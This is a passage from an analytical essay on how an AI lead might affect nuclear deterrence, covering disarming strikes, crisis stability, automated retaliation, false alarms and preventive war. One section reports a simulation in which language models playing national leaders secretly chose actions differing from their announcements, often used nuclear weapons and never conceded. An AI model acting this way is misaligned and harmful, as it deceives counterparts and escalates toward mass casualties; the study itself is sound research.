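The 13 percent figure assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. In a real war their fates would be linked. If the attacker loses track of a submarine, every warhead on board survives, and there may be as many as 200.

The same is true of the defence, since one software fault or convincing decoy can defeat every interceptor at once. When that happens, all 20 warheads that survived the strike get through.

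The strike and the defence can also fail against the same warheads. Those that survive the strike are probably on the quietest submarines, which may fire from directions the defence covers poorly. If the interceptors stop 90 percent of ordinary missiles but only half of those fired from these submarines, ten of 20 surviving warheads arrive instead of two.

However, linked failures do not always make a clean victory less likely. Suppose half of the rival's 400 warheads are on one submarine, which the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking, and the attacker is certain to destroy everything else. On average, 20 warheads still survive and two arrive. But a reckless leader might prefer this gamble, because the attacker now escapes unharmed nine times out of ten, although about 20 warheads arrive the other time.

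Independence is a generous assumption mainly because it makes the worst outcomes look almost impossible. If each of 400 warheads had an independent 0.5 percent chance of arriving, ten or more would arrive in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. In the single-submarine case, about 20 would arrive in one attempt out of ten.

### Odds that nobody can test

All these calculations treat d and k as known, but Fearon doubts that even an AGI could estimate the odds that a strike would succeed when nobody can rehearse it. In the Perry World House volume, he contrasts such a strike with a national air traffic system, which is also enormously complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from its failures. He argues that replacing people with machines would not solve the problem, because it would introduce a lot of hardware and software that could also fail.

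Small errors in estimating each step's reliability matter a great deal when a plan has many steps. If a plan has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.99 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 90 percent of the time. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, that falls to 37 percent. An attacker would need thousands of realistic trials of each step to tell these cases apart. By a standard statistical rule, the attacker would have to see a step work about 11,400 times in a row to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 3,800 attempts. No country has tested interceptors against realistic decoys nearly that many times.

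An attacker could still rehearse parts of the plan. Its navy could follow real submarines for months and record how often it lost them, and its air force could fire missiles at copies of the rival's silos. It could also assign several weapons to each target, so that the plan could tolerate some failures. These measures would reduce the uncertainty, but the navy's records would not cover submarines it had never detected, and no exercise could show whether all the parts would work together within the same few minutes.

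Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, conclude that states are unlikely to attempt a disarming strike unless it is certain to succeed. According to the summary of their 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), even a strike that was 95 percent effective would not change the stakes, because the surviving 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. China would have 30 of its 600 warheads left after such a strike.

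In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines advisers telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe them and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that nobody had ever used for this. Winter-Levy adds that the danger of failure is much easier to picture than the danger of holding back, because leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what life would be like if a rival had won the AI race.

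The 95 percent argument is persuasive if one accepts Bundy's standard, but it fails by McNamara's, since 30 warheads are less than a sixth of the roughly 200 his threshold required. The demand for a sure bet also seems too strong as a general rule, because governments have often gone to war on poor odds when they thought peace was dangerous too.

### Leaders who might accept losing a city

Strategists have argued for decades about how much damage an attacker would accept. As Winter-Levy described the debate to 80,000 Hours, most academics think that once a rival can destroy several cities, additional weapons hardly matter. The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that it makes sense to target an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage. He thinks technology cannot settle the question, because how much damage is unacceptable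 depends on the stakes and the particular leaders.

A leader's tolerance can matter more than large improvements in weapons. Take the example with 400 warheads again, and suppose that each one that arrives destroys one city. The same strike has these chances of success, depending on what the leader would accept:

| Cities the leader would accept losing | Chance of an acceptable result |
|---|---|
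| None | 13% |
| Up to one | 40% |
| Up to two | 68% |
| Up to four | 95% |

A plan that looks hopeless to one leader would look nearly certain to another. (If failures came together, the last figure would be too optimistic.)

Pimpale accordingly treats the attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two" as one of the main factors in whether a strike is feasible. He suggests that authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb such losses. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting, so a regime can survive losses far beyond anything in the table. But the Soviet government did not choose those losses, as a dictator who started a nuclear war would. The capital, with the dictator's supporters in it, would also be an obvious target for the surviving warheads.

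Fearon guesses that a premeditated strike is unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough advantage in one. He does not rule it out, and notes that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear reckless leaders.

The comparison changes if a leader expects nuclear war anyway. In the worked example, if the rival fired all 400 warheads first, 40 would arrive, assuming the interceptors could still stop 90 percent of an attack that large. Striking first would reduce this to two. A leader who only wanted to minimise the average number of arrivals would therefore do better to strike first whenever the chance of a full attack by the rival was above 5 percent. This threshold equals the share of warheads that the first strike misses, so a strike that destroyed 99 percent would lower it to 1 percent.

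In a year without a crisis, few leaders would put the chance of a full nuclear attack near 5 percent. They might in a war that was going badly, and the prospect of losing a city or two would then no longer strongly deter them from attacking. The calculation leaves out the value of the peace that might have lasted, which is a good reason not to act on it, but a frightened government might not believe that peace was still possible.

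### Threats instead of a strike

The leading state might never need to launch its strike. Pimpale considers a government that openly displays its ability to disarm its rival. If the rival saw that it had no chance of surviving a nuclear war, it might give in without a fight. No one would die, and spies could not ruin the plan by exposing it. But the rival would know what it was up against and could work on countermeasures.

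Neither state can be sure whether any of the weaker state's warheads would get through. In the example with 400 warheads, there is an 87 percent chance that the stronger state loses at least one city and a 13 percent chance that the weaker state does no damage at all. The weaker state could expect devastation in either case if the war spread to its cities. It has more to fear if it thinks the stronger state is willing to take the risk.

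Advocates of damage limitation rely on this when they argue, as Winter-Levy explains, that a state's threats to escalate become more credible if its opponent merely believes the state could limit the damage to itself. By the V/D rule, a state whose AI lead cut its expected losses to a tenth could accept ten times the risk over the same dispute, say 20 percent instead of 2.

By McNamara's figures, a 95 percent effective strike might achieve a reduction of roughly that size. He expected 400 warheads to kill over a third of the Soviet population. At the average rate for the first hundred, about 370,000 deaths each, the 20 warheads left after such a strike would kill 7.4 million people, or 3 percent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the first few warheads would probably hit the largest cities and kill more people than average. Even so, the claim that such a strike changes little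 looks weaker for bargaining than for a deliberate attack.

But in Fearon's auction the weaker state can still raise its bid over anything it regards as vital. If neither side backs down, the stronger state has to choose between giving way and launching a strike it is not fully confident will work.

Even a completely successful attack might not make the target state obey. Pimpale thinks a state that could not retaliate would be at the aggressor's mercy, but Winter-Levy points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Afghanistan over two decades, even though the Taliban had no nuclear weapons. The ability to destroy a country is enough to win some concessions from it, but governing it would also require soldiers and officials.

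### Could AI make an attacker too confident?

Fearon's argument shows that an attacker should be unsure, but its leaders may not be. They may believe an estimate they cannot check, especially if the system that produced it has been right about many other things. The tendency to trust machines too readily is called automation bias.

Choosing the best-looking of many plans can make an attacker overconfident. Suppose an AI system examines 100 plans for a disarming strike, each of which really has a 60 percent chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The best-looking plan will appear to have about an 85 percent chance, because it is the one whose chance the system overestimated most. Examining more plans makes the overestimate larger. The system could correct for this only if it had a way to measure how large its errors were, and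 no such strike has ever happened to check its estimates against.

Horowitz suggests that automation bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI. That is plausible for systems that people use every day, because they see the mistakes, but nobody will gain such experience with disarming strikes. Worse, a government might learn to trust its AI in conventional wars, where it could check the results, and then extend that trust to a nuclear plan it had no way to check.

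AI could also make leaders more cautious. A system that accurately reported the uncertainty in its estimates might make an overconfident general less confident, and leaders could use competing systems to check the same plan for flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions. But that offers no protection if the leader wants to attack and is looking for an estimate that supports the decision.

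### How far does doubt protect the weaker state?

The weaker state can add to the attacker's doubt at fairly low cost. Fearon observes that traffickers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a nuclear state could not smuggle small bombs into an enemy's territory in the same way. The attacker would lose a city to one bomb hidden in a port, even if it stopped every missile. The weaker state might not have to hide a bomb at all, as long as the attacker could not rule it out. But this is a dangerous way to deter an attack, because a government that believed there were nuclear weapons in its cities might feel it was already under attack.

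Doubt about whether a first strike would work probably gives a country with several hundred warheads on different kinds of carrier strong protection against a deliberate attack in peacetime. The attacker would give up a tolerable peace for a gamble whose odds it could not measure, and even with very good weapons it would probably lose a city. A country with a few dozen warheads has less protection, because the attacker can make more mistakes and still escape unharmed. Doubt protects any country less once its opponent believes that nuclear war is coming anyway, and it does little to prevent pressure over matters not worth a nuclear war.

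The attacker's doubt also does little to reassure the weaker state. Its leaders may calculate that only two of their 400 warheads would get through, and they cannot know whether their opponent thinks like Bundy or like McNamara. They are likely to want a larger margin. Horowitz expects that the less confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

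## Could fear of a first strike cause a war that neither side wants?

Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work restrains leaders less in a severe crisis, because once they believe war is coming anyway, their main concern is who fires first.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), where he uses the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

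### When does it pay to strike first?

Suppose that a state loses nothing if peace holds, *a* if it strikes first in a nuclear war, and *b* if its rival strikes first. If the rival will attack with probability *q*, the state's expected loss is *qb* if it waits and *a* if it strikes. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss when *q* is greater than *a/b*. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk".

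Suppose both sides have secure forces, and a state would suffer 100 units of harm if it were struck first and 95 if it struck first, because its rival would retaliate. It should then strike only if it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. If accurate weapons and missile defences cut the harm from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. The state wants war no more than before, but it now has reason to attack on weaker evidence.

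An AI lead would mainly lower the leader's threshold for striking first. The lagging state's threshold would hardly change, since striking first would not save it from the leader's large arsenal. It might suffer less by waiting if the leader planned to use small warheads and target only missiles. The lagging state has a motive to strike first only if it hopes to limit the damage, or if it would count failing to harm its enemy as a loss. But because it knows that the leader's threshold has fallen, it may protect itself in ways that the leader mistakes for preparations to attack.

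Ellsberg also notes that setbacks short of war can weaken deterrence by making peace less attractive. If c is the harm a state expects from peace, its threshold becomes (a − c)/(b − c). For a laggard with a at 95 and b at 100, the threshold is 90 percent when c is 50 and 75 percent when c is 80. It reaches zero only when c is 95. A laggard would therefore strike on slight evidence only if it expected peace to be nearly as bad as nuclear war.

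RAND analysts used the same comparison to assess whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compare how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and perhaps was attacked. They call the balance stable if neither superpower thinks the other has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Kent and Thaler developed the method further in *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

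We can turn this comparison into a simple index by multiplying the two sides' ratios:

index = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂).

When the index is close to 1, neither side gains much by striking first. If both ratios are 0.95, the index is 0.90. If one side's ratio falls to 0.3, the index falls to about 0.29, and if both do, it falls to 0.09. The index can hide the danger when only one side's ratio is low, because one state is enough to start a war. Two states with ratios of about 0.53 would also score roughly 0.29, but neither would be as quick to strike as a state with a ratio of 0.3.

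### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling's main result is somewhat reassuring, because in his game a small risk of being attacked does not justify striking first. Each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack, so both want peace. But each has some known chance, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or a motive that others have misread. With these payoffs, a player should attack only if the other's P is above 0.5.

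If both players have a P of 0.2, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, and the chance that each attacks stays at 0.2. If one player's P is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, the first player foresees this, and both attack. Worrying about the other side's worries either adds nothing to the chance of an attack or makes war certain, so it never raises that chance from 20 percent to, say, 40.

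A long crisis can still push calm players over the limit. If a player has a 10 percent chance of attacking irrationally on each turn, its chance of doing so within n turns is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at the seventh turn. An opponent that can see seven turns ahead should therefore attack at once.

The result changes if people shoot because they are nervous. The householder's fear makes the burglar nervous, which frightens the householder more, and both become more likely to shoot. Suppose that each side's chance of firing is 2 percent plus k times the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2/(1 − k) percent, which is 4 percent when k is 0.5 and 20 percent when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, they keep rising until someone fires.

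A government can behave like this even if none of its members panics. Schelling imagines a group that decides by vote, where worse news makes a majority for war more likely but not certain. Warning systems can have a similar effect. They can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and Schelling writes that, for a given budget, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. A frightened government will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival more to fear.

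Schelling concludes that a state can gain by making its rival safer, which goes against military instinct. He compares the rivals to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same reasoning, a state far ahead in AI might help its rival build better warning sensors, or visibly give up weapons that are useful only in a surprise attack.

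### Why a partial shield can be worse than none

A limited missile defence protects a state much better if that state has struck first. Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and the leader's first strike would destroy 80 percent of them. The table shows how many of the remaining warheads would get through, depending on how many the defence can stop. For simplicity, we assume that damage is proportional to the number that get through.

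| Warheads the defence can stop | Arrivals if the leader strikes first | Arrivals if the rival strikes first | Leader's threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| 5 | 75 | 395 | 19% |
| 60 | 20 | 340 | 6% |
| 80 | 0 | 320 | 0% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | No reason to strike |

A defence that stops 60 warheads makes the leader a little safer if the rival attacks first and much safer if the leader does. The leader therefore has reason to strike even if it sees only a 6 percent chance that the rival will attack, and the rival can make the same calculation. The motive disappears only when the defence can stop the whole arsenal, which would be far more expensive than stopping the warheads that survive a first strike.

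Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion about the superpowers. They judged first-strike stability to be robust at the time, but found that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally weaken it. A thin defence against accidents, unauthorised launches and attacks by smaller countries might do little harm, as in the table's second row, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. They also thought that any move to a world where defence was stronger than offence would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers, presumably because missile defences do not stop aircraft.

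Geist and Lohn extend the worry to AI systems that track a rival's launchers. They suggest that a system that is nearly effective might be even more dangerous than one that already works. The rival still has forces that it could use before losing them, and the system's owner may want to act before the rival learns to hide its launchers better.

### How might a frightened state respond?

The most obvious response is to build more missiles. Schelling points out that although people usually argue for limiting the number of missiles, worries about surprise attack can be a reason to have more. If each side has ten single-warhead missiles, and each missile destroys its target nine times out of ten, an all-out attack leaves the victim with one missile on average. If each side has 200, the victim is left with 20, which is a much better deterrent.

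But this depends on the kind of missile. One with ten warheads can threaten several silos at once, and it is also a tempting target because the enemy can destroy all ten by hitting one silo. Russia had planned to scrap its large missiles of this type and rely more on mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think Russia changed its plan because it feared the launchers would not survive, and developed the Sarmat, a large missile that it may have to launch during an attack to avoid losing it. If they are right, Russia has already turned to a more dangerous weapon because it believes the United States might be able to find its launchers, whether or not it can.

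Ellsberg describes a similar mistake on the American side. Around 1960, the United States was considering medium-range missiles in Europe that stood in the open and took a long time to launch. Soviet missiles and bombers could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation but a lot to an American first strike. This would have lowered the threshold for striking first on both sides. Submarines and well-protected missiles make a surprise attack by the enemy less attractive, and they add much less to their owner's ability to launch one.

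Dispersing submarines and launchers also helps, but doing so during a crisis may alarm the opponent. If a government keeps more of its force dispersed all the time, its opponent won't have to interpret a sudden change.

Launch on warning makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it may not leave enough time for a decision. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. A government in this position would be tempted to let generals launch without its approval, or to automate part of the decision.

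Protecting the command system reduces this pressure. According to Hermann, who studied crisis stability between the superpowers, experts generally accepted that both sides would be safer if they were confident that their command systems, as well as their weapons, could survive an attack. Leaders don't need to launch immediately if they expect to be able to give the order later. The Arms Control Association also urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, though a state has to trust its surviving forces before it can safely do so.

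A defensive measure aimed at one country may also alarm others. The United States wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of small nuclear powers such as North Korea. Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own forces. An agreement between two rivals would not remove this problem, because nine states have nuclear weapons.

### Why automate retaliation?

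A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe, because once an enemy's missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody at home and may invite further attacks. The enemy might gamble that the surviving leaders will see this and hold their fire. A state can remove this doubt by arranging beforehand that it will have no choice but to retaliate, which strategists call solving a *commitment problem*.

In the late 1950s the RAND strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to an extreme with the *doomsday machine*, a computer that would recognise unacceptable provocations and retaliate without human approval. Geist and Lohn explain that Kahn meant it as a thought experiment about how *not* to conduct nuclear strategy. The machine would make the threat believable, but nobody could stop it after a false alarm. It would deter only enemies who knew of it and understood what would set it off.

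The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was more cautious. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would give local commanders launch authority and send up rockets to broadcast the order. Geist and Lohn report that Russian media claim the system still exists and uses some kind of AI.

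Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to start a war over an unclear warning. They could wait, because they knew that killing them would not prevent retaliation. But if a fault had produced false signs of an attack while communications with Moscow were down, commanders could have received authority to launch when there was no war. Geist and Lohn observe that large automatic retaliation is ideal for deterring a surprise attack but likely to lead to disaster in a crisis, when leaders need to be able to limit their response.

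A state can also use automation to force concessions. Schelling imagines a black box containing a roulette wheel, which its owner cannot switch off until the opponent complies. The wheel spins each day, and on an unlucky number the box starts a war. A threat of certain war would be useless, since the owner would suffer too. A small daily risk may work, because the opponent can end it by giving in quickly. If the risk is 1 percent a week, the chance of war is about 4 percent after four weeks and 41 percent after a year, so even a modest threat can become disastrous for both sides if the opponent holds out.

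Automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control, according to survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). This finding supports Schelling's reasoning about commitment and gives a losing state a reason to automate. But survey respondents know that no war will follow, and they may judge a threat differently from a leader with an hour to respond.

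### What false alarms show

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning. This is hard to establish, because his superiors would still have had to believe the report and decide to launch. But they would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

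An alarm is more likely to be real when an attack was already more likely. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months. If the chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million, an alarm is real only about 1 percent of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 10,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. A state with a threshold of 95 percent should still wait, but a state with a threshold of 30 percent should fire.

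AI might reduce the number of false alarms. If they became a hundred times rarer, the total danger would be much smaller. However, an alarm during the same crisis would now be real 99 percent of the time, so the officer on duty would have far less reason to doubt it and would probably believe the rare false one.

It would also be hard to verify that the system was that good. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones to learn from. An enemy or a third party might feed it false signals. He worries that governments that trust such a system too much might cut back on watch officers or remove them altogether.

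### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Payne tested how AI models behave when they command nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

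| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages amount to three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Payne describes these as GPT-5.2's own choices in a few footnotes, but his main text makes clear that they weren't. The two accidents resemble Schelling's picture of brinkmanship, in which the brink is a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, and a player who goes far enough down it can fall without choosing to.

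No model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Governments might face similar pressure if they came to believe that an AI race had a point of no return.

The study's limits make these rates unreliable as predictions. It included only 21 games, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory, and their nuclear strikes killed no real people. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States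 and China.

No nuclear power is known to let a language model decide whether to launch, so the experiment is more relevant to AI advisers, which might suggest options to a president or predict an opponent's next move. In the simulation, the models predicted their opponents fairly well most of the time but badly misjudged some of the most important moves. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

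### How small risks accumulate

A risk that looks tolerable in any one year can become large over a lifetime. If each year's risk is independent, a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war adds up to about 39 percent over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a 0.1 percent annual chance adds up to about 5 percent. So a policy that made a deliberate attack slightly less likely, but added even half a percentage point a year to the risk of an accidental one, could easily increase the overall risk of war.

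Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have avoided one since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, the chance of avoiding war for 77 years would have been about 2 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 46 percent. This record is therefore good evidence against a very high average risk, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from a much smaller one.

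The years are not really independent or equally dangerous. Most of the risk probably comes from a few crises, and an AI race could add more of them. Five years at a 5 percent annual risk of war, followed by 45 years at 0.1 percent, would give a total risk of about 26 percent, most of it from the first five years. Getting through a short dangerous period might therefore matter more than improving an already safe peace.

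### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI could also make a war by mistake less likely. Better sensors and analysis could help a government recognise a false alarm, better camouflage and decoys could protect its missiles from attack, and more reliable communications could reduce its need to delegate the launch decision. Geist and Lohn suggest that an effective AI adviser could reduce human error and the risk of miscalculation, but many of the experts they consulted feared that an enemy could hack such an adviser or mislead it with false data.

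Horowitz adds that many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Officers want equipment that works, and testing requirements already slow the American military's adoption of AI. Leaders also want to control when and how a war escalates, so they are reluctant to hand the decision to a machine. But governments that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike might think a risky machine is better than none.

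In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but much AI progress is hidden in data, code and private computing centres. States that can't tell a defensive system from an offensive one assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

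Her remedy is to develop AGI quickly and fairly openly. Governments could follow their rivals' progress through published tests and their use of computing power. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for example to see how an opponent might interpret a blockade. Rivals might then come to similar views of which moves were likely to cause a war, even if they disagreed about everything else.

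The weak point in Kreps's argument is that it assumes a moderate level of openness, though she concedes that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy. Her remedy also treats AGI mainly as a forecasting tool. If the same systems could help find submarines, clear evidence of a rival's progress might be more frightening than uncertainty, and could give the state that is behind a reason to attack the rival's project. Forecasts would calm a crisis only if both sides trusted them, which would be difficult when each suspects the other of manipulating the data.

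Speed may also increase the risk in each year. Brundage argues in the same volume that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Suppose that a slow path means 25 years of ambiguity at a risk of 1 percent a year, or about 22 percent in total. A fast path means only five years of ambiguity. If the fast path raises the annual risk to 3 percent, the total falls to 14 percent and Kreps is right. If it raises the annual risk to 5 percent, the total is about 23 percent, so racing does not reduce the risk.

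Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time hurrying could save. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, so hurrying will add danger without removing much uncertainty.

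## Would a rival attack before the advantage arrives?

A state that is falling behind in AI might also start a preventive war, without any crisis, because it expects to be helpless in a few years. Its leaders would have to see the advantage coming and believe in it (premise 3), and conclude that acting is better than waiting (premise 5).

### Why promises are not enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is another commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise to respect its neighbours once it is strong, but by then nobody will be able to hold it to its word. On Fearon's account, the declining state may fight now because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a later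 peace, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory of major wars on a similar idea in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that the states that start such wars are typically militarily strong but expect a deep decline they cannot stop. In an AI race, this description fits Russia, with its huge arsenal and tiny AI industry, better than China, which is only months behind the United States.

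### A worked example

Call the whole of what two states are competing for 1. The lagging state expects to get 0.5 if power stays balanced and 0 if its rival gains dominance. Fighting now, while the two are still evenly matched, would bring it 0.5 minus the cost of the war, c. If p is the chance that the rival will gain dominance, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − p) on average. War is then the better choice when

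0.5 − c > 0.5(1 − p), or p > 2c.

If the loss from war would be 0.3, the lagging state attacks when it thinks the chance of dominance is above 60 percent. If the loss would be 0.6, that chance would have to be above 120 percent, which is impossible, so the state never attacks.

That result depends on giving subjugation a value of zero. A government that expects its leaders to be shot or its country to disappear may give it a negative value, −u. The threshold then becomes c/(0.5 + u). At a cost of 0.6, war can make sense only if u is greater than 0.1, and when u is 0.5 the threshold is back at 60 percent.

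The example also shows how a reliable promise would help both states. Suppose the rising state is certain to gain dominance, and war reduces the lagging state's expected payoff by 0.3. Fighting an even war then leaves the lagging state with 0.2, so it would prefer peace with a guaranteed 0.3. The rising state would also prefer to keep the other 0.7 than to fight. Both end up worse off because nobody can guarantee the lagging state its 0.3.

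AI might make some promises easier to keep. Delaney suggests that the United States could forbid its AI models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without this rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly. China would also need some way to check that the rule worked and that every model had it.

### What the example leaves out

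The calculation assumes that fighting always ends the rival's bid for dominance. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds with probability q, and that the race continues if it fails. An attack is then worthwhile only when p × q > 2c. If the cost c is 0.3, even a state that is certain it will be dominated should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent.

The threshold is much lower for sabotage that carries only a small loss for the attacker. If that loss is 0.05, sabotage is worthwhile once p × q is above 0.1, so a 40 percent chance of dominance and a 30 percent chance of success would be enough. This helps to explain why writers on AI expect sabotage long before open war.

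But the loss from sabotage is small only if sabotage does not escalate. Suppose that the lagging state would lose 5 in a nuclear war, ten times what it has in peacetime. A 2 percent risk of nuclear war raises the expected loss from sabotage to 0.15, so sabotage is worthwhile only if p × q is above 0.3. A 10 percent risk raises the expected loss to 0.55, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile, however frightened the state is, unless it also values subjugation below zero.

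The example also assumes that the government decides only once. A real government can wait a year and reassess, which is valuable if its information is improving but dangerous if the target is becoming harder to reach. And a successful attack may only delay the advantage. A year's delay is very valuable to a state that can use it to catch up, but does little for one with no AI industry.

### What governments did in earlier cases

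The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end, but they did not attack to prolong it, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. However, the United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence also considered 1953 the most likely year for the first Soviet test, so officials thought they had more time than they did. Their restraint shows that a motive for preventive war is often not enough to start one. It is weaker evidence of how a government would act if it knew exactly when its chance to attack would end.

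The Soviet Union is a closer parallel to a lagging state in an AI race. It used secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project to build its own bomb. It copied partly because it had no realistic way to attack the American laboratories, but copying did restore the balance within four years.

Some people did call for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist but proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or only wanted to threaten one so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy. Either way, his case shows that even someone who hates war can accept the argument for prevention. It is weak evidence of how governments would act, because Russell did not have to order an attack himself.

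In the early 1960s American officials studied how to stop China's nuclear programme by force. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. Some officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power. In the terms of the example, p was low, so even a limited war was not worth fighting. A government that expected permanent subjugation would have had a stronger reason to attack.

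Rendall and colleagues, citing Copeland, note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare sabotage of AI projects to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, like China before 1964, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China could now use theirs to retaliate for an attack on their AI projects.

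### Reasons a rival might hold back

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency could make them careless about losing control of AI, but it also makes them less likely to attack. A government that puts p at 10 percent will not start a war that would do 0.3 in damage, even if the true value of p is 90 percent.

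China's leaders may well have such doubts. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. But public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government believes, and Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI's effects become more visible.

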